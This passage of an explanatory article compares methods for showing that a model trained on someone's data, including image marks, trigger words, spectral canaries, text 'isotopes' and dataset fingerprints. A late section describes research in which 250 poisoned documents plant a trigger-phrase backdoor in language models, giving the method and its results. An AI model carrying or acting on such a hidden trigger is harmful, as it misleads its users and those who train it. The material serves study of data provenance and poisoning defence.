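| Radioactive data | Query access is enough | No | Yes, at a cost | Distillation worked with 2% of the images marked |
| Poisoning to improve membership or property inference | No change to labels | Yes | No | *Truth Serum* and *SNAP* both add mislabelled examples |
| Poisoning to improve membership or property inference | Query access is enough | No | Yes | Both can work from a model's outputs |
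| Clean-label poisoning | No knowledge of the model when marking | No | Sometimes | The brightness ramp of Barni and colleagues needs none |
| MembershipTracker | All five | Not included | Yes | Taylor needs only marked selfies, comparison photos and queries |

Only the last row reflects newer work. The distillation result was already in the 2020 paper on radioactive data, and the entry on labels contradicts Wenger and colleagues' own statement that these methods require control of labels.

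Another recent method, by Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), meets the requirements on labels and access. As with *RepoMark*, the owner publishes one of two versions of each item, chosen at random, but this method also works for images. When Chen and Pattabiraman tested it on CIFAR100, it succeeded every time with 1% of the dataset marked, but only 20% of the time with 0.1%. It is therefore better suited to the owner of a large collection than to Taylor.

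The table also has no column for false accusations. Isotopes would do badly on that measure because two unused marks often have different effects. MembershipTracker had far fewer false positives, but its comparison groups contain other people's photos, and the model might recognise Taylor's selfies more easily than those.

Taylor could avoid this by adapting the ranking test for isotopes. This would mean making 99 other versions of the original selfies, each with a different random stripe pattern and fresh noise, and checking whether the published version has the lowest average loss. This variant would bring MembershipTracker closer to a feature test, since the versions would differ only in their marks, but Chen and Pattabiraman did not test it.

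## Do the distinctions hold for models that generate text and images?

The distinctions still hold, but they need new definitions. With a classifier, Taylor could watch the probability of the label "Taylor". Image generators and language models have no such label. An image generator takes a written request, called a prompt, and returns a picture. A language model returns text, which it builds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

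The tester has to look for a mark's effect in what the model generates. For images, the tester usually trains a separate classifier to recognise the mark and runs it on the model's output. For text, the tester can compare the probabilities the model gives to different tokens. If the service returns only text, the tester can count how often the model produces one wording rather than another.

Misclassification is also not a useful sign of a backdoor for these models, because most prompts have no single correct answer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead characterises backdoors by malicious behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions, such as when the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

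### Three definitions without labels

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DIAGNOSIS*, give a formula that shows how marks and triggers differ in an image generator. Suppose an owner puts a mark on some images before publishing them. The strength of the mark in a generator G is

$$\text{strength} = \Pr[G(\eta(q)) \text{ has the mark}]$$

where q is an ordinary prompt and η is a rule that either leaves the prompt alone or adds a trigger word. If η leaves the prompt alone, the formula measures how often the mark turns up in ordinary pictures. If the mark turns up only with the trigger word, the model has the structure of a backdoor, although the planted behaviour may be harmless.

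In a classifier, Taylor's mark and an attacker's trigger are both patterns in the input. In an image generator, the mark is in the output and the trigger is in the prompt, so an owner can use one without the other.

| | What the person submits | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Feature test | Ordinary prompts, or prompts related to the feature | The outputs show the feature more than they would if no training data had it |
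| Membership test | The picture or passage in question, or part of it | The model reconstructs or predicts it better than it would without having trained on it |
| Backdoor | A prompt with the trigger | The planted behaviour is common with the trigger and rare without it |

Wang and colleagues distinguish "element-level" memorisation, such as of a colour style, from "sample-level" memorisation of a whole image. This is nearly the same as the distinction between feature tests and membership tests. *RECOVER* (2026) describes a membership test that identifies individual fine-tuning images by how well they are preserved when the generator encodes and reconstructs them with some randomness. The test does not require altering the images beforehand.

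### Marks with a trigger word

In DIAGNOSIS, the mark is a slight warp that people can barely see. The owner trains a classifier to recognise the warp, generates 50 pictures with the suspect model and uses the classifier to count how many have it. In each of nine fine-tuning experiments, the method correctly classified 20 models that had trained on warped images and 20 that hadn't. On average, 91% of the pictures from the first group had the warp, compared with 5% from the second.

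The owner can also add a trigger word to the captions of the warped images and use it in the test prompts. This makes a large difference when only a few images have the warp:

| Share of images warped | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures with the warp, no trigger word in captions or prompts | 0% | 2% | 12% | 14% | 38% | 96% |
| Generated pictures with the warp, trigger word in both | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

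The test needs the warp to appear in about seven of the 50 generated pictures, so without a trigger word it only just succeeds when 20% of the training images have the warp. This is probably because a generator imitates its training data, so a mark on 2% of the training images should rarely appear in its pictures. The trigger word identifies the warped images, because every training image with the word in its caption has the warp. In a face classifier, the label "Taylor" identifies the images with Taylor's mark in the same way.

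*EnTruth* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a trigger differently. The owner leaves the original images unchanged and adds new ones, usually 0.5% of the dataset. The new images share a template, such as a billboard or a picture frame, but its contents differ from image to image, so a search for duplicates won't find them. Their captions begin with an invented word. A generator that trains on them learns to produce the template whenever the prompt starts with that word.

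Ren and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate and has a maximum of 1. EnTruth scored between 0.987 and 1 with one generated picture per test, on three datasets and two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the definition above, EnTruth plants a backdoor, but a harmless one that produces a picture frame. A positive result shows that the trainer used the added images. If the trainer removed those images and kept everything else, the test should be negative.

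Trigger words depend on the trainer keeping the owner's captions, but a company can easily generate new ones with an automatic captioning tool. Ren and colleagues therefore put fruit in every template. New captions would probably mention fruit, and the owner could then use that word as the trigger. This method got a perfect F1 score with 30 pictures per test.

### SpectralCanary

A test that works with ordinary prompts avoids this problem. *Towards Reliable Verification of Unauthorized Data Usage in Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called SIREN. One neural network learns a faint signal to add to every image, and another later checks generated images for that signal. *SpectralCanary* (Ho, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a fixed formula.

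Their method relies on the fact that every picture is mathematically a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and colour, and high-frequency waves make up edges and fine texture. The owner picks one secret picture, the canary, and blends its low frequencies into every image:

$$\hat X = (1-\alpha M)X + \alpha M V, \qquad M = e^{-r^2/(2c^2)}$$

X is the strength of a wave in the original image, V is its strength in the canary and r is its frequency. The formula is the same as the one for blending Taylor's mark, but applied to waves instead of pixels. At the usual settings of α = 0.02 and c = 0.2, the canary contributes 2% at the lowest frequency, 1.2% at r = 0.2 and less than 0.1% at r = 0.5, the frequency of the finest horizontal detail a picture can hold. Isotopes usually needed α = 0.4, though the two α values aren't strictly comparable.

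Suppose someone fine-tunes an image generator on Taylor's selfies to make new pictures of Taylor. The test works as follows:

1. Before posting the selfies, Taylor blends the canary into all of them and leaves the captions alone.
2. Taylor trains a classifier, the verifier, to tell the marked selfies from the originals.
3. Taylor asks the suspect generator for pictures, using ordinary captions as prompts.
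4. The verifier scores each picture, and Taylor compares the scores with those of pictures from generators that trained on unmarked data.

Ho and colleagues compared four methods on Pokémon images. They fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion under four conditions: ordinary training, random cropping and recolouring, new captions, and redrawing every training image with another generator. The detection rates in the table are true positive rates for single images at a false positive rate of 1%.

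| Method | What the owner adds | Test prompts | Average detection rate | Lowest of eight | Models classified correctly from 30 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralCanary | A low-frequency trace in every image | Ordinary | 91.1% | 65.9% | 94.8% |
| EnTruth | Extra images with a template | With trigger | 73.2% | 19.4% | 86.4% |
| SIREN | A learned signal in every image | Ordinary | 52.6% | 6.9% | 81.5% |
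| DIAGNOSIS | A warp in 20% of images | With trigger | 32.2% | 0.4% | 80.1% |

New captions gave both trigger methods their lowest results. For EnTruth on the newer generator, they cut the detection rate from 94% to 36%, and using "fruit" as the trigger gave 15%. The perfect score that Ren and colleagues reported may differ partly because they pooled 30 pictures. Ho and colleagues also had to rebuild EnTruth from its description because they found no official code. The comparison favours SpectralCanary in one respect, since it marked every image while the trigger methods marked or added far fewer.

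With the same settings, SpectralCanary detected an average of 92.4% of pictures across five collections on the newer generator, ranging from 78.9% for satellite images to 100% for Pokémon and sketches. Putting the trace in low frequencies seems to matter. When Ho and colleagues put an equally strong trace in the high frequencies of medical images, the detection rate was 9.7%, compared with 98.6% for low frequencies.

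A positive result is evidence about a feature. The generator doesn't have to reproduce any of Taylor's selfies, and the result doesn't show which ones the trainer used. A stranger also has no trigger to exploit. In their survey of image protection, Zhang and colleagues distinguish such marks from protections meant to make a model fail, because the owner wants only a signal that a chosen verifier can recognise. The trace slightly affects every picture the generator makes, but a standard measure of picture quality barely changed on average.

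### False positives in SpectralCanary

The 1% false positive rate applies to single pictures, but an accusation concerns a model. To judge a model, Ho and colleagues averaged the scores of 30 pictures and set a threshold halfway between the averages for one marked and one unmarked model. They then tested 40 other marked models and 40 other unmarked ones. SpectralCanary flagged none of the unmarked models, whereas DIAGNOSIS had a false positive rate of 27.5% in one of the eight settings.

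With no false positives in 40 models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 7%. The 40 models were also very similar, since all came from two generators and one collection of Pokémon pictures. The fixed threshold can also miss real use of the data. When the trainer cropped and recoloured images for the newer generator, SpectralCanary detected only 17% of the marked models, because those changes weakened the trace and the threshold didn't allow for them.

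Ho and colleagues also use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of scores. If 90% of the scores from unmarked models fall below some value but only 20% of the suspect's do, the gap there is 0.7. With 30 pictures from the suspect and 300 for comparison, a gap that large has a p-value well below one in a million. But this shows only that the suspect's pictures differ from those of the comparison models. Pictures from a generator fine-tuned on someone else's art might also differ, if that art happened to share the canary's broad areas of colour.

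They report how often this test detects marked models, but not how often it flags unmarked ones. They advise calibrating it on a wide range of independent models and advise against treating a positive result as proof of unauthorised use. Their main experiments use one fixed canary, so the p-values lack the guarantee that comes from drawing a mark at random.

The canary must also stay secret, since anyone who has it and knows the settings can almost exactly reverse the blending. Ho and colleagues did not establish whether the trace survives when a trainer mixes the marked collection into a much larger one. The results therefore apply to someone who fine-tunes a generator on Taylor's selfies, but not to a company that adds the selfies to millions of other photos.

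### "Information isotopes" in text

*Evidencing Unauthorized Training Data from AI Generated Content using Information Isotopes* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses "isotopes" to mean different wordings with the same meaning, not marked photos as in Wenger and colleagues' work. If a news article reports that a mayor "scrapped" a plan, "scrapped", "abandoned" and "dropped" might form one group. The writer adds nothing to the article, so the test can work on text published years earlier.

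The method, called InfoTracer, has four steps:

1. Choose words or phrases in the suspect text that a model should find much easier to recover if it trained on the text. Two other models help to estimate this.
2. Generate alternatives that mean the same in that context.
3. Give the suspect model the surrounding text and ask it to pick the original wording.
4. Average its success rate over all the chosen words.

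The test needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial services that don't reveal probabilities. Qi and colleagues tried it on six of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They used 300 news articles from 2022, which were probably in the training data, and 300 from 2024, which the models couldn't have trained on. The models recovered 76.1% of the nouns in the older articles and 54.5% in the newer ones. The test was unreliable on single paragraphs, with 68.4% accuracy for GPT-3.5. With 40 paragraphs, or about 10,000 words, accuracy exceeded 99%.

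InfoTracer performs membership inference when the tester has one passage and dataset inference when the tester pools many passages. Qi and colleagues define the task as determining whether a given entry or dataset was in the training data, and the tester must have the text. A feature-level test would instead look for a feature such as a phrase that a writer had planted on many pages.

Their p-value depends on how many standard deviations the model's success rate lies above the rate expected for unused text:

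$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_n}{\sqrt{p_n(1-p_n)/N}}$$

Here p̂ is the share of N words that the model recovers, and pₙ is the share it would recover without having trained on the text. The p-value is the area under a standard bell curve to the right of z. With the rates for nouns, the p-value is about 0.03 for 20 words and about 0.000007 for 100.

This depends on knowing pₙ. If the tester uses newer articles to estimate it at 54.5%, but a model would recover 60% of the words in older articles without having trained on them, then a test on 1,000 words would give a false accusation with a p-value of about 0.0002. Such a gap is plausible because the model has read much more about the events of 2022, and earlier membership tests had the same problem with old and new Wikipedia text. Qi and colleagues report that InfoTracer also works when used and unused texts come from the same distribution, which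 suggests that dates don't explain all of its success. A writer could avoid the problem by choosing between two wordings at random before publishing, but this would add a mark to the text.

### Fingerprints of a source

In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use no planted mark, but they test for the overall character of a dataset. Their method is for an owner who discovers a leak too late to mark the data.

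In their example, an online clinic suspects that someone fine-tuned a language model on its conversations between patients and doctors. The trainer claims to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. The clinic can query the model but can't see its output probabilities. The trainer may have used only part of the data, paraphrased it, or trained one model on it and used that model to train another.

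Huang and colleagues reason that the trainer can't remove every trace of the clinic's data without losing what made it useful. Fine-tuning pulls the model's output towards the training data in subject matter and wording. The auditor therefore has the model generate text with as little influence from outside prompts as possible, then measures how closely that text matches the clinic's conversations in meaning and word choice together. Meaning alone would not be enough, because any medical chatbot discusses symptoms and infections.

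Words typical of the clinic's data, such as "query" and "consult", stayed prominent in the model's output after all three kinds of evasion. "ChatDoctor" did too, although it looks more like an accident of how someone prepared the dataset than something a doctor would write. If so, it is an unplanned feature, like the pink background behind Tony Blair.

In this example, a standard membership test ranked the two sets of conversations in the wrong order. Lower scores should indicate training data, but after paraphrasing, the clinic's conversations averaged 0.411 and ChatGPT's averaged 0.115. Huang and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's conversations being simpler and so easier for any model to predict. They report that their own audit remained reliable under all three kinds of evasion.

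In their formal game, a coin flip decides whether the training data comes from the owner's source or an independent one, which is close to the property inference game. The test doesn't show that the trainer used any particular conversation, and it is meant to work even when the auditor and the trainer have different parts of the clinic's data. For the same reason, it might not distinguish the clinic's data from that of another clinic whose doctors write similarly. The trainer could also have obtained the clinic's style legitimately, for example by licensing a different set of its conversations.

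### Planting a backdoor in a language model

Souly and colleagues tested how many documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce meaningless text after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured its effect by how much less predictable the text became when they added the trigger to a prompt.

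The attack worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their data. In further experiments, including one where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

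The definition of a backdoor still applies to these behaviours, although none of them involves a wrong label. In the language experiment, Souly and colleagues checked that the model switched to German with the trigger and stayed in English both without it and with a similar phrase. The check with the similar phrase resembles Taylor's external mark, because it shows that the model responds to this trigger and not to any odd phrase.

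They tested only a few simple behaviours. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted at this stage survive the safety training that companies normally do afterwards.

### Would 250 documents be enough for a feature test?

These results suggest that a fixed number of marked pages could stay detectable as training sets grow, even though their share shrinks. A feature test might also work with fewer than 250 marked pages, because a small shift in probabilities can be detectable long before a trigger reliably changes what the model writes.

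But 250 examples may not be enough for other features. The attackers' documents pair a distinctive phrase with bizarre text that nothing else in the training data explains. Learning a mark on ordinary, sensible writing would improve the model's predictions much less, just as Taylor's mark adds little to what Taylor's face already reveals. Many natural features, such as a fondness for semicolons, are also common in other documents.

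The attacker also knows which prompt will bring out the behaviour. In the DIAGNOSIS experiments, a warp on 2% of the images was detectable only when the captions of those images had a trigger word that the owner could use in the test prompts. A tester may therefore miss a rare feature that isn't tied to anything distinctive enough to put in a prompt. This makes the result of Souly and colleagues more relevant to planted marks with a distinctive context than to unplanned features.

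The experiments also provide little evidence about membership inference. A model that responds to the trigger must have trained on a fair number of the poisoned documents, but if it trained on 250 out of 500, its response would be much the same whichever 250 they were.
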